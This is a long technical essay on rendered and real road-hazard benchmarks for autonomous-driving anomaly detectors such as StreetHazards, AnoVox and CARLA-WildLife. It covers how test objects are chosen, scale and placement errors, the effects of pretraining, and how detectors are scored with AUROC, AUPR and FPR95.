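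The AnoVox paper attributes the difficulty partly to its stricter definition, because most detectors look for deviations from the Cityscapes classes. But the dataset also has many small objects and many frames without any anomaly. The paper doesn't test the definition on its own, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from it.

### Whales and tyres

Lists of improbable objects are defensible because nobody can list everything that might lie in a road, so a detector has to respond to unfamiliar objects in general. A team that knew the test consisted of tyres and mattresses could train a detector for those two, and it would miss other unfamiliar objects. Using a hundred unrelated kinds of object makes this harder. It also covers a wide range of shapes and surfaces, and a designer needs only a 3D model to add another kind.

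The objection is that success at detecting whales is little evidence that a system will detect the objects drivers actually meet. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, and fallen cargo together accounted for nearly half of the debris crashes in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's Michigan sample. Neither StreetHazards nor CARLA-WildLife lists a tyre or any other loose vehicle part. Both cover cargo better, with sofas, beds and refrigerators in StreetHazards and canoes, pallets and tarpaulins in CARLA-WildLife. StreetHazards includes moose but not the smaller deer that American drivers hit far more often, and CARLA-WildLife has no deer of any kind. Neither dataset has a chain or a gate, the objects in the Waymo collisions that NHTSA investigated.

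The Michigan figures are only a rough guide. They cover police-reported crashes in one state, so they describe debris that drivers failed to avoid safely, not all debris on the road. Still, the mismatch over tyres is too large for the sample to explain.

The mismatch matters because some strange objects are harder for detectors to pick out than others. Maag and colleagues ran one detector on CARLA-WildLife and reported results by object type, including FPR95, the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. FPR95 was 0.2% for pigs and jet skis, 4.7% for pallets, 10.3% for crows and 18.5% for folded cartons.

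Pallets and cartons are among the most likely cargo on the list, and they were much harder to detect than the jet ski. Maag and colleagues point to shape as a reason, since the detector did badly on flat and narrow objects. Their real videos showed a similar pattern, with an FPR95 of 0.06% for umbrellas and 10.5% for crutches. Each of these simulated types has only three to six examples, so the exact figures could easily change. But real debris is often flat or thin, like a strip of tyre tread or a chain, and a test full of large animals would tend to hide this weakness.

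Improbable objects are therefore worth including, but a detector's average score over them doesn't estimate how it would do on a real road. Separate scores for each kind of object would let readers leave out improbable ones such as whales. CARLA-WildLife and AnoVox allow this because they record what each object is. StreetHazards doesn't record this, which is also why its fire engines can't be scored separately.

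### What a pretrained network has already seen

All four rules concern the driving data, but most networks are trained on many other images first. Developers usually start with a backbone (the part of a network that turns an image into numerical features) already trained on a large general collection. The classic collection is ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories include grey whale, zebra, fire engine, submarine, pirate ship and bassoon, all of which have counterparts in StreetHazards.

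Hendrycks and colleagues addressed this problem in a separate experiment on whole photographs. Their networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so they chose 20 unknown classes that don't occur in it, such as octopus and rhinoceros. They describe no such check for StreetHazards, though its dolphins and bats would have passed, since both are among the 20.

Newer backbones make such a check almost impossible. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from a huge set of images without labels. Both training sets very likely include photographs of nearly every kind of object in a commercial 3D model library. The table of normality in AnoVox has no row for pretraining, so even its strict rule covers only part of a network's training data.

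Pretraining on this scale seems to help. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used 1,000 randomly chosen image classes as known and another 1,000 as unknown. Detectors built on CLIP or DINOv2 beat those built on models trained on ImageNet by a large margin. DINOv2 did better than CLIP when the unknown classes were closely related to the known ones.

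The evidence from road images is less uniform. Shoeb and colleagues applied a simple uncertainty score to a network with a DINOv2 backbone and got an AUPR of 43% on RoadObstacle21 and 37% on a cleaned-up version of Lost and Found. A comparable score on an earlier network got 16% and 30%, respectively. The networks differ in more than their pretraining, so the backbone may not account for the whole gain.

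These results have two possible explanations. The large backbones may produce better features, which would help with any object, or their training data may have included the "unknown" objects. A network trained on thousands of zebra images can represent a zebra as quite distinct from a car or a pedestrian, even if it has no output class for zebras. The zebra is then easy to separate from the street, but the test has measured how the network handles a familiar object without an output class, rather than a new object.

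A detector with a pretrained backbone may already have seen the kinds of objects that a test counts as unknown. This may not matter much to a car maker, since a production system can use a pretrained backbone too. The web has plenty of pictures of tyres, ladders and mattresses, but fewer of shredded tyres and crushed cartons seen from a low camera at dusk, so an object's condition may be a better source of unfamiliarity than its category. A test of a pretrained detector could support the stronger claim that it copes with objects it has never seen only if the test used shapes invented for it.

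Pretraining also affects which detectors the object list favours. *COOkeD* (2025) compares CLIP-based detectors with ordinary classifiers on whole images. The CLIP-based detectors were generally stronger on "far" unknowns, which have little in common with the known classes, but an ordinary classifier could be strong on "near" ones. In a street scene, the whale is a far unknown and the fire engine a near one. If the pattern holds for individual pixels, adding whales to a test would favour CLIP-based detectors, while adding fire engines would favour ordinary classifiers.

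Some researchers now avoid the question of categories. The method in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to find the road, because an unknown object has no name to search for. It then treats patches of low confidence within the road as possible objects. A rough or patterned road surface can also lower the confidence, so the method adds a depth estimate to suppress false alarms on smooth areas. Here "unknown" means "not road", much as in the obstacle task of Chan and colleagues, so it no longer matters whether the backbone's training data included the object.

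### Choosing objects by filter or language model

Researchers have also tried to choose objects more systematically. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) started from ModelNet and removed categories, such as cars and people, that overlap with three real lidar datasets. They also removed objects that seemed out of place in traffic, such as aeroplanes and guitars. This left 29 categories, nearly all household goods, such as bathtubs, bookshelves, vases and games consoles.

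The filter excludes the fire engine because it removes all vehicles. The remaining objects may still not be new, since a chair outside a café could be in the real scans without its own label. The filter also doesn't select objects that are likely to be found on a road. Mosco and colleagues kept wardrobes and range hoods and resized them to stand in for debris. They also drew objects at random, so in one of their test sets range hoods appear 57 times and bottles 49 times. Tyres don't appear at all, though they ought to be near the top of any list based on crashes.

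Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. They used the answers to create training examples for a detector, but a designer could choose test objects in the same way. The 90 entries include tyres, cardboard, styrofoam and deer, none of which are in StreetHazards. However, the list also includes three versions of traffic cones, and 62 of its entries are animals, such as the walrus, manatee and platypus. The request was for unusual objects and did not specify objects that fall off lorries.

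Twenty of the 90 categories occur in the real test photographs, nine of them road debris and 11 animals. The team removed these 20 from the training examples, and in a separate run removed 20 others that don't occur in the tests. For one detector, average precision on Lost and Found fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the matching categories, and to 25.1% without the others. For another detector, removing the matching categories hurt slightly more, but the losses were at most 1.5 points. In training, variety seems to have helped about as much as a match with the test, but this doesn't show that a varied test predicts performance on debris.

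A more specific request can produce harder cases. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes EOE, a method that prompts a language model for categories that look like a known one, such as three that resemble a horse. For a driving perception test, the same prompt about cars or pedestrians might yield golf carts and shop mannequins. A designer could also ask for common kinds of lost cargo and compare the answers with crash reports, which would put the tyre back on the list.

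## Sizes and positions that would not occur on a road

A tyre on the object list can still be rendered three metres across or hanging in the air above a garden. In an appendix to the StreetHazards paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their objects may not be at their natural scale or in places where such objects would occur.

Maag and colleagues write that in most StreetHazards scenes the strange object is somewhere irrelevant to safety, such as in the background or on ground where no car can drive. Bogdoll and colleagues also find in their survey that most of the anomalies have no bearing on driving, and that many have unrealistic sizes or implausible locations. The two judgements aren't independent, because Svenja Uhlemeyer and Kamil Kowol worked on both papers. The survey overlays all of a dataset's anomaly masks in one picture, which shows where in the frame the objects appear but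 not whether they stand on the road.

An object can be in a plausible place without being relevant to driving, and the reverse is also true. A car needn't react to a sofa beside some bins on the pavement, which is a plausible place for a sofa, but a whale in the lane would block it. Real footage also contains many irrelevant anomalies. The survey covers CODA, a family of datasets that label unusual objects in existing driving recordings, and in most of them, most of the objects are at the side of the road. Moving every rendered object into the lane would therefore make a test more relevant to safety without making it more like ordinary footage.

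### How a model gets the wrong size

A 3D file stores the corners of its triangles as numbers without a unit of measurement. If a chair's height is 0.9, the artist probably meant metres, but Unreal Engine uses centimetres, so without a conversion the chair is nine millimetres tall, which anyone would notice. The mistake is harder to notice when the engine reads inches as centimetres, because the object shrinks by a factor of only 2.54. A cow 1.5 metres tall becomes 59 centimetres tall, and on an empty street it could pass for a calf.

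Conversion doesn't help with the many library files that have no stated scale. *SceneNet RGB-D*, a 2016 project that rendered furnished rooms, had this problem with most models in public libraries because their artists had never recorded a physical size. Software that generates 3D models from photographs has made the problem worse. Some of these programs scale every object to fit a cube of fixed size, so a mouse and a lorry come out equally large (Salehi, Perkins and colleagues, *AmaraSpatial-10K*, 2026).

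Salehi and colleagues also measured sizes in Objaverse, a public collection of about 800,000 models. They picked out 181 chairs, sofas and stools, whose heights ranged from two centimetres to 115 kilometres. Only 17.7% were between 0.6 and 1.1 metres, the range that a language model had given as plausible, compared with 56.7% of the seats in a collection from the researchers' own company, Zero One Creative. The researchers were presenting that collection, so they had a reason to show Objaverse at its worst. But the language model's ranges hold up fairly well, since about 90% of measured heights from Amazon's furniture and household goods fell inside them.

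A file also has an origin, the point that is placed at the coordinates the builder chooses. If the origin is in the middle of the object, the lower half ends up below the road surface, and if it is below the base, the object floats. In one test of scene-building software, Salehi and colleagues found that 19% of the Objaverse models had their origin at floor level, compared with 89.9% of the company's models.

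### Two cows of the same height

A single image doesn't directly show how large an object is, because its height in pixels, $fh/d$, depends on its distance $d$ as well as its real height $h$. For StreetHazards images, the focal length $f$ is 640 pixels if the camera had CARLA's default view. A cow 1.5 metres tall and 40 metres away would then be $640 \times 1.5 / 40 = 24$ pixels tall, and so would a cow imported at half size and placed 20 metres away.

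The feet give the difference away. For a level camera at height $c$ above a flat road, a point on the road at distance $d$ appears

$$y = \frac{f \cdot c}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon. With the camera at 1.5 metres, the full-size cow's feet are 24 pixels below the horizon and the half-size cow's are 48. Dividing one formula by the other removes the distance:

$$h = c \cdot \frac{h_{\text{pixels}}}{y}$$

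The first cow is $1.5 \times 24/24 = 1.5$ metres tall and the second is $1.5 \times 24/48 = 0.75$ metres tall. Anything that can find the horizon and the point where an object touches the ground can therefore tell a small object from a distant one.

This fails if the object floats. Suppose the half-size cow hangs 0.75 metres above the road, still 20 metres away. Its feet are now 24 pixels below the horizon, and its outline matches that of the full-size cow at 40 metres. A detector can tell the two apart only from other clues, such as a shadow in the wrong place or a lidar measurement of the true distance. A badly placed origin can therefore harm a test more than an object that looks slightly wrong, because it removes evidence a detector could use to work out the scale.

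### What a size error does to the warning time

How far away a car must detect an object depends on how long it takes to stop. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 65 metres to stop ($12.5 + 52.1$), assuming half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s². A box 0.3 metres high is about 3 pixels tall at that distance, but it is still worth stopping for. Choe, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HazardNet*, a debris detector developed largely at Nvidia, put the danger threshold at half that height, because a vehicle that drives over anything taller than 15 centimetres may roll or leave its path.

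If the builder doubles the box's size by mistake, it is 6 pixels tall at 65 metres and 3 pixels tall at 130 metres. A detector that needs 3 pixels would seem to find it 65 metres earlier, giving 2.6 seconds more warning at this speed than it would for the real box.

An object's size in the image also depends on the camera. The car that recorded the real lidar dataset STU also carried cameras 1,928 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, which put more pixels on the road ahead. In an image from one of these cameras, the same box would be about 8 pixels tall at 65 metres. A correctly sized box in a StreetHazards-style image can therefore be harder to see than it would be for a real car with a narrower lens, and an oversized box may accidentally make up for part of this difference.

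### What happens to the score

Most scores for anomaly segmentation count pixels, so an object twice as tall and twice as wide counts four times as much. A cow standing sideways 10 metres away covers roughly 10,000 pixels at this resolution, and the box at 65 metres covers about 9. If both are in one image, a detector that marks the entire cow and misses the box has still found more than 99.9% of the anomalous pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues scored each image separately and averaged the results, which stops a cow from outweighing a box in another image, but not a box in the same image.

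Small hazards are also scarce in test data generally. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, anomalies cover 0.11% of the average Lost and Found image and 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly image. Even 0.11% of a StreetHazards-sized image would be about 1,000 pixels, over a hundred times as many as the distant box covers.

When objects are placed away from the road, the score partly reflects how well a detector responds to novelty, such as a grand piano on a lawn, rather than to things the car might hit. Objects beside the road also appear among fences, shopfronts and parked cars, which are easier to confuse with them than the fairly uniform asphalt of the road. False alarms in this background lower the score, even though a flagged shop window on the far pavement need not make the car brake. A detector could therefore do badly on StreetHazards because of the roadside background and still be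 good at finding obstacles in its lane, or the reverse.

An odd size or position can also make an object easier or harder to detect. If an unfamiliar setting lowers the segmentation network's confidence, a detector that uses low confidence as its signal is more likely to flag the object. But the setting can also lead the network to mislabel the object confidently. If the network's classes include aircraft and it has learned to associate them with the space above rooftops, it might label a floating pig as an aircraft, and the detector would then miss it.

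### Experiments on size, distance and context

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how context affects object recognition by rendering household objects in virtual flats with the Unity game engine and violating one expectation at a time. The researchers raised an object by 25 centimetres so that nothing supported it, moved it to an unlikely place (a microwave in the bathroom, for example), or enlarged it to two, three or four times its size. The 15,773 images show 36 kinds of object. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed the name of the marked object. The researchers gave the same task to their own network, CRTNet, which processes the object and its surroundings separately before combining them.

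Each change lowered accuracy for both people and CRTNet, with the largest drops for small objects. The result for size is the most surprising, because larger objects are normally easier to recognise, yet enlarging an object made it harder to name.

Bomatter and colleagues then used an existing set of pasted photographs to check that the effect wasn't limited to rendered images. The table shows the percentage of objects that people and two networks named correctly when the background suited the object and when it didn't. The smaller objects spanned about two degrees of the viewer's field of vision, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and the larger ones spanned about eight degrees.

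| | Small, fitting background | Small, odd background | Large, fitting background | Large, odd background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.6 | 22.3 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| CRTNet | 81.4 | 41.2 | 87.7 | 66.4 |
| DenseNet | 42.3 | 39.7 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

DenseNet, an ordinary image classifier, received only a cropped picture of the object with a thin margin around it, so the background could hardly mislead it. CRTNet also used the surroundings, and it lost half its accuracy on small objects when the surroundings didn't fit them. An implausible scene therefore reduces some networks' accuracy far more than others', and could reverse their ranking if the gap between them were smaller. But these tests required naming a familiar object whose position was given. An anomaly detector has to locate objects of unknown classes, and a setting that makes recognition harder might make them easier to detect.

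Other researchers treat wrong size as an anomaly in itself. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) describes 106,036 altered images of everyday objects. In 33,899 of them, the only anomaly is an object enlarged to two to five times its original size. A detector trained on such images could flag an oversized dog in StreetHazards because of its size alone, and would then miss a dog of normal size.

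The best figures on how distance affects the detection of road hazards come from real lidar scans. Nekrasov and colleagues split the results on STU by distance and measured average precision, which is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. Their strongest baseline scored 7.6% for anomalies within 10 metres, 8.5% at 10 to 20 metres, 3.4% at 20 to 30, 0.4% at 30 to 40, and 0.03% at 40 to 50. It had lost nearly all its ability to detect anomalies at distances well short of the 65 metres in the stopping example. The same method scored 14.4% on sequences with large objects, 4.3% on medium ones and 2.5% on small ones. However, Nekrasov and colleagues defined size by the number of laser points per metre of the object's height, so a "large" object may simply be one that the car passed closely.

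AnoVox has comparable figures from rendered scenes. The camera method that Bogdoll and colleagues tested on it had an AUPR of 2.3% on big objects and 0.01% on small ones. The lidar method did no worse on small objects (0.21%) than on big ones (0.17%), but scores this low mean it detected almost nothing of any size. The big and small objects in AnoVox are also different kinds of object, so they differ in shape and texture as well as size.

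Choe and colleagues trained HazardNet on real road images with rendered debris inserted, then tested it on photographs of real debris. Its mean average precision was 35% for objects 8 to 25 pixels high and 41% for those between 25 and 100 pixels, but only 6% for larger ones. The team cared most about distant debris, so the training images contained few objects close to the car, and HazardNet had not learned what debris looks like at short range.

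None of these experiments measures how the anomaly score changes when only the size or position of a rendered hazard on a road changes. The closest ones use kitchenware or compare different objects. The two cows suggest a way to do it. If a dataset builder renders an object at full size at 40 metres and again at half size at 20 metres, both versions cover the same number of pixels, and the only differences are where the object touches the road and what part of the road surrounds it. A detector that scores the two versions differently is responding to something other than the number of pixels the object covers. Enlarging the object in place would not separate these causes, because it also adds pixels.

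### Getting the size right

Builders can correct sizes with measurements of real things. *SceneNet RGB-D* (2016) took furniture heights from rooms that other researchers had recorded with a depth camera. It scaled each model, keeping its proportions, to a height drawn at random from the measurements for its class. This works if the class is narrow, but "lamp" covers both bedside and floor lamps, and a squat bedside lamp scaled to a floor lamp's height ended up with dimensions closer to a refrigerator's. The method would work even less well for road debris, since "rock", "branch" and "cardboard box" have no typical height.

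Newer methods estimate the size of each object separately. Salehi and colleagues had a language model estimate the dimensions of every object in their collection, and three employees who hadn't written the paper judged 95.5% of a sample of 314 objects to be plausibly sized. *USDCraft* (2026), a system that prepares models with moving parts for simulators, estimates the scale from a picture when the file seems to have none. It doesn't revise that estimate later, so any mistake stays in the finished model.

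Estimating sizes automatically makes sense for ten thousand models. StreetHazards has only 250, so one person could look up the height of each in a day or two. Someone would still have to choose sizes for the dinosaurs and Pokémon characters in some datasets, because a dinosaur model could correctly be the size of a real dinosaur or of a plastic toy.

### Getting the position right

In a simulator, the exact height of the road is known, so an object whose origin is set correctly can be placed on it without estimation. Placing an object in a real photograph takes more work, and the methods used show what good placement involves.

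In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) calculate how many pixels wide a one-metre object would be at each point on the road. For a level camera this is $y/c$, which gives 16 pixels for the cow at 40 metres and 32 for the one at 20. They lay a grid over the road, with points 3.5 metres apart along it and one metre apart across it, shift each point slightly at random, and paste an object at some of them. The objects are cut-outs of cars, people, signs and traffic lights from Cityscapes. They use only cut-outs whose size in pixels already suits the spot and never rescale them.

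They ignore the object's true size in doing this, because cars and people only stand in for unknown debris. A distant car can become an obstacle the size of a suitcase. They want apparent size to fall with distance as it would on a real road. They also give the detector the map of pixel widths, so that it can learn to ignore leaves just in front of the car while still flagging an equally small patch far ahead.

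On RoadObstacle21, the system from Lis and colleagues reached an F1 score of 67.1%, while Road Inpainting, an earlier method that pasted objects at random sizes and places, scored 36.0%. On Lost and Found, the scores were 68.6% and 52.3%. This F1 score credits whole objects found and penalises false ones. The two systems differ in their networks as well as their object placement, so these results don't show how much the placement contributed. By a pixel score, two other methods comfortably beat Lis and colleagues on RoadObstacle21.

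The method assumes a flat road and a known camera tilt, and its errors grow with distance. A one-degree error in the tilt moves the estimated horizon by 11 pixels when $f$ is 640. At 40 metres, the cow's feet are 24 pixels below the horizon, but this error could make them seem 13 or 35 pixels below it, which would put the cow at about 75 or 27 metres. Lidar doesn't remove the difficulty. Nekrasov and colleagues used a standard program to separate the ground from everything else in the STU scans. The program worked at short range, but further away it often mistook road for objects and objects for road.

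Choe and colleagues add rules about traffic. They place debris on the car's planned path, in a neighbouring lane or on the shoulder, up to 300 metres away and at least 10 pixels tall. The software rejects positions that would leave an object hovering over a lorry or in the sky, but allows debris to hide part of a car behind it. Before placement, a simulator turns each object at random and lets it settle under gravity, so a ladder doesn't balance on one leg. However, the light on the object may not match the photograph, and the object casts no shadow on the road, which removes one clue to where it touches the ground.

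A minimum of 10 pixels excludes specks that nobody could label, but it also excludes small objects farther away. With the 640-pixel focal length, a box 0.3 metres high falls below 10 pixels beyond about 19 metres. Researchers could not use images filtered this way to test whether a car at 90 km/h would detect the box in time.

### Keeping hazards on the road

Maag and colleagues avoid irrelevant objects by putting all of theirs on the road. In their real videos, Street Obstacle Sequences, they also score only the drivable area. A detector therefore loses no points for flagging a shop window and gets credit only for finding objects that the car might hit.

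These videos begin when the car is 20 metres from the obstacle. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 23 metres to stop at 50 km/h, so the recordings start slightly too late at that speed and far too late at motorway speeds. A test that covers only the last few metres shows little about safety, even if the obstacles are placed correctly on the road. Leaving out the verge also excludes a deer that is about to cross.

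In AnoVox, Bogdoll and colleagues sort the objects into five size classes, from "tiny" to "huge", and record each object's position and size. Testers can report results for small objects separately, so that results for large objects don't obscure them. The classes don't reveal scaling mistakes, because a tyre three metres across would count as a big object.

In the automatic scenes, objects lie scattered around the centres of the lanes along the car's route. Collisions are likely there, but real debris also gathers at the edges and on the shoulder, so a detector trained on these scenes could learn to detect objects mainly in the middle of the lane. The large objects that the team arranged by hand in an open area have the least typical surroundings.

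For the nine falling objects, the builders let the physics software determine the final position instead of posing each object by hand. Simulated gravity prevents most floating and also produces the fall itself, which is hard to stage on a real road. It does not correct scale, so a tyre of the wrong size will lie as flat as a correct one, and a tyre with a poor collision shape may still hover slightly or sink into the asphalt.

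### Undersized cars in a roadside simulation

The clearest measurement of how size errors affect detection comes from ordinary traffic. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, Chen and Kuo (2026) describe their entry in a contest to detect road users with lidar sensors beside an intersection in Hannover and another in Los Angeles. Contestants could train only on simulated data that the organisers supplied from digital twins, which are CARLA copies of the two sites. The test used real scans. Before adjusting their detector, Chen and Kuo compared the objects in the simulated and real data.

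| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Car, Hannover (extent of its laser points) | 3.4 × 1.4 m, top at 1.2 m | 4.0 × 1.8 m, top at 1.5 m |
| Points on a car within 10 m | 213 | 406 |
| Points on a car at 30 to 40 m | 38 | 70 |
| Truck, Los Angeles (median size) | 5.2 × 2.1 × 2.1 m | 7.8 × 2.8 × 2.6 m |

The simulated objects were too small and had too few points even for their size. Seen from the side, a real car had about one and a half times the area of a simulated one but nearly twice as many points.

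Chen and Kuo enlarged each simulated object to the median size of its real counterpart, except where it would then have touched a neighbour, and kept its base in place. They also kept more of the laser points on objects when thinning the scans to the density of the test data. Retraining three detectors on the corrected scans raised their average precision for cars from 0.557–0.570 to 0.623–0.636. Their average precision for bicycles roughly doubled, but only to about 0.08. In Los Angeles, adding a detector trained on corrected trucks raised the truck score by 0.064. The same correction did not help with smaller vehicles there, whose simulated sizes were already closer to the real ones.

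The contest counted a detection only if the predicted box and the true one shared at least half of their combined volume. A box with the simulated truck's dimensions, placed perfectly inside the real truck's box, shares only 40% of the combined volume. A detector that had learned the simulated size exactly would therefore have received no credit for finding a typical real truck.

The corrected training combined two changes, so the gains can't be credited to size alone. The study also concerns training on simulated scans and testing on real ones, whereas rendered hazard datasets are mostly used for testing. The study still shows that a 15% error in length, too small to notice in a street scene, can accompany a measurable loss. The same correction would be hard to apply to hazards because debris, unlike trucks, has no meaningful median size.

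### Implausible scenes as stress tests

Bogdoll and colleagues partly defend strange sizes and positions by arguing that such sights can occur on real roads, for example on billboards. The example is weak because an elephant on a billboard is a flat picture and part of the billboard, so a car should drive past it. The correct answer would be different for a solid elephant of the same size in the same place.

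Unusual sizes and positions that can occur on a road make better test cases. A mattress that has just come off a roof rack is in mid-air, a parade may include an inflatable animal several metres tall, and a lorry can carry a statue. A detector that works only when objects have familiar sizes and stand on the ground will fail in these cases, which a simulator can produce safely.

An implausible scene is most useful for diagnosing a detector alongside a plausible one. If a detector flags a cow standing in the lane but misses the same cow placed a metre higher, the failure shows that it depended on the cow's position, which a developer can address. An average over hundreds of implausible scenes is much less useful, because nobody knows how often each kind would occur. Testers would have to report results for the two kinds of scene separately. They could do so with a dataset that recorded each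 object's true size and height above the road, but StreetHazards users would have to sort the test images by eye.

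## How detectors are scored, and what they have scored

Even when every object in a test has the right size and position, the result depends on how the detector converts the network's output into an anomaly score for each pixel and how the tester combines those scores, nearly a million per image, into a single number.

### Two scores from the same network

The simplest detectors need nothing beyond the segmentation network itself. Its raw class scores $z_k$ are called logits, and softmax turns them into the probabilities $p_k$. Maximum softmax probability treats a low winning probability as a sign of an unknown object. MaxLogit, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in the StreetHazards paper, uses the winning logit instead:

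$$s_{\text{softmax}} = -\max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k$$

The minus signs make a higher score mean a more anomalous pixel. The two can rank the same pixels differently, as in this invented example with three classes:

| Pixel | Road logit | Vehicle logit | Wall logit | Highest probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asphalt | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | 10 |
| Edge between a parked car and a wall | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 8 |
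| Mattress | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.91 | 3 |

By maximum softmax, the edge of the parked car is the most anomalous pixel, because the network can't decide between two familiar classes. By MaxLogit it is the mattress, because no class has much support there. Writing out the softmax formula for the winning class shows where the difference comes from:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding 10 to each of the mattress's three logits would raise both terms on the right by 10 but leave the probability at 0.91. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so it loses their overall level, which MaxLogit keeps.

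Hendrycks and colleagues saw this effect in their images. Both methods wrongly flagged the outlines of ordinary objects, but MaxLogit did so less. They suggest that as one class gives way to the next at an outline, the highest logit stays about the same while the probability dips.

MaxLogit relies on the tendency of networks to give low logits to things they have never seen. Training does not guarantee this, because it adjusts the probabilities and leaves the overall level of the logits free. If the mattress had a wall logit of 12, both methods would rate it as more normal than the edge of the car.

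Both scores remain in use as baselines, partly because they take almost no time to compute. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark that applies them to lidar, measured at most 0.17 milliseconds of extra computing time on networks that take 51 to 104 milliseconds per scan.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The tester picks a threshold, and the detector flags every pixel that scores above it. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous.

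Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other, and the area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Many papers report average precision, a slightly different way of computing the same area. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so 5% can be a poor result on one dataset and a fair one on another. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels.

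Normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, which makes some of these figures look better than they are. A StreetHazards image has $1280 \times 720 = 921{,}600$ pixels. Suppose 1% of them, or 9,216, belong to an anomaly. At an FPR95 of 26.5%, MaxLogit's result on StreetHazards, the detector flags

$$0.95 \times 9{,}216 \approx 8{,}800 \quad \text{anomalous pixels and} \quad 0.265 \times 912{,}384 \approx 242{,}000 \quad \text{normal ones.}$$

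MaxLogit's precision is about 3.5%, and it flags more than a quarter of the street along with the object. Its AUROC of 89.3% doesn't reveal this. FPR95 would have to fall below 1% for half of the flagged pixels to be anomalous.

Lidar data is even more imbalanced. *ReinSeg* (2026), a detector that combines lidar with cameras, uses 1,960 scans from the real dataset STU, in which 87,499 of 193.9 million points are anomalous. An FPR95 of 1% would mean nearly 1,000 wrongly flagged points in the average scan and a precision of about 4%. *ReinSeg* therefore reports their number as well as the rate.

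FPR95 can also be too harsh. It depends on the hardest few percent of anomalous pixels, which may be the thin legs of a chair whose seat and back the detector flagged easily. A car could still brake for that chair. But the hardest pixels may also make up an entire distant box, and FPR95 does not distinguish between the two cases.

### Averaging image by image

Hendrycks and colleagues averaged per-image results because the 1.4 billion pixel scores in the StreetHazards test set would not fit in memory together. These averages differ from the results the same detector would get if all pixels were pooled.

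A detector might score an object's pixels at 0.9 in a sunny image, where the normal pixels reach 0.5 and a fifth of them are above 0.4. In a dusk image of the same size, it might score the object at 0.4 and everything else below 0.3. Each image alone has an FPR95 of zero, because a suitable threshold separates the object from the normal pixels perfectly. When the images are pooled, the threshold must drop to 0.4 to catch the object at dusk, and it then flags a tenth of all the normal pixels. Per-image scoring in effect gives the detector a new threshold for each image, chosen with knowledge of the answer, whereas a car has to use a threshold set in advance.

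Averaging can also make a detector look worse than pooling does. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 5% on each of nine images of a nearby cow and 100% on a tenth image, of a distant box. The average is 14.5%. If the pixels from all ten images were pooled, the box would account for so few of the anomalous pixels that the detector could miss it entirely and still have an FPR95 of about 5%.

A per-image average leaves out images with no anomaly, because a 95% detection rate is undefined for them. False alarms on those images therefore never count. StreetHazards loses no images this way because all its test images contain anomalies, but AnoVox would lose about 85% of its camera frames.

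The FPR95 of 26.5% is thus an average over 1,500 different thresholds, and the 3.5% precision holds only for an image that matches that average. Conventions for combining images still vary. The scoring script that Yan and Elger (2026) published with their detector pools all images by default and offers the per-image average as an option. *ReinSeg* reports pooled scores and also scores each of 19 recorded sequences separately, so that a long sequence can't dominate.

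### StreetHazards since 2019

The original StreetHazards results are now mainly of historical interest. All the detectors except the autoencoder used the same convolutional segmentation network.

| Detector (2019) | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 26.5 | 89.3 | 10.6 |
| Maximum softmax | 33.7 | 87.7 | 6.6 |
| Dropout | 79.4 | 69.9 | 7.5 |
| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 65.7 | 1.5 |
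| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 66.1 | 2.2 |

Dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output changes. The confidence branch is an extra output that learns to predict when the network is wrong. The autoencoder compresses the image, redraws it, and treats badly redrawn areas as anomalous. This works for finding product defects, but a street has too much ordinary detail that is also hard to redraw.

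Dropout beat maximum softmax on AUPR but did far worse on the other two measures. It probably ranked some anomalous pixels as very anomalous and others among the most normal in the image. Its first detections would then be relatively accurate, but finding nearly all the anomalous pixels would mean flagging most of the street. So the choice between the two detectors depends on whether a team uses AUPR or FPR95.

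The highest score on Wizwand's *Anomaly Detection on StreetHazards*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, is cDNP's AUPR of 46.2%, with an FPR95 of 14.9%. cDNP, a method from *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), stores 100,000 feature vectors from normal training images and counts part of a new image as anomalous if it is far from even its three nearest neighbours in the store. The leaderboard doesn't show how each team averaged its scores, so the rise in AUPR from 10.6% to 46.2% may be partly due to different averaging. In the image with 1% anomalous pixels, cDNP's FPR95 would still mean a precision of only about 6%.

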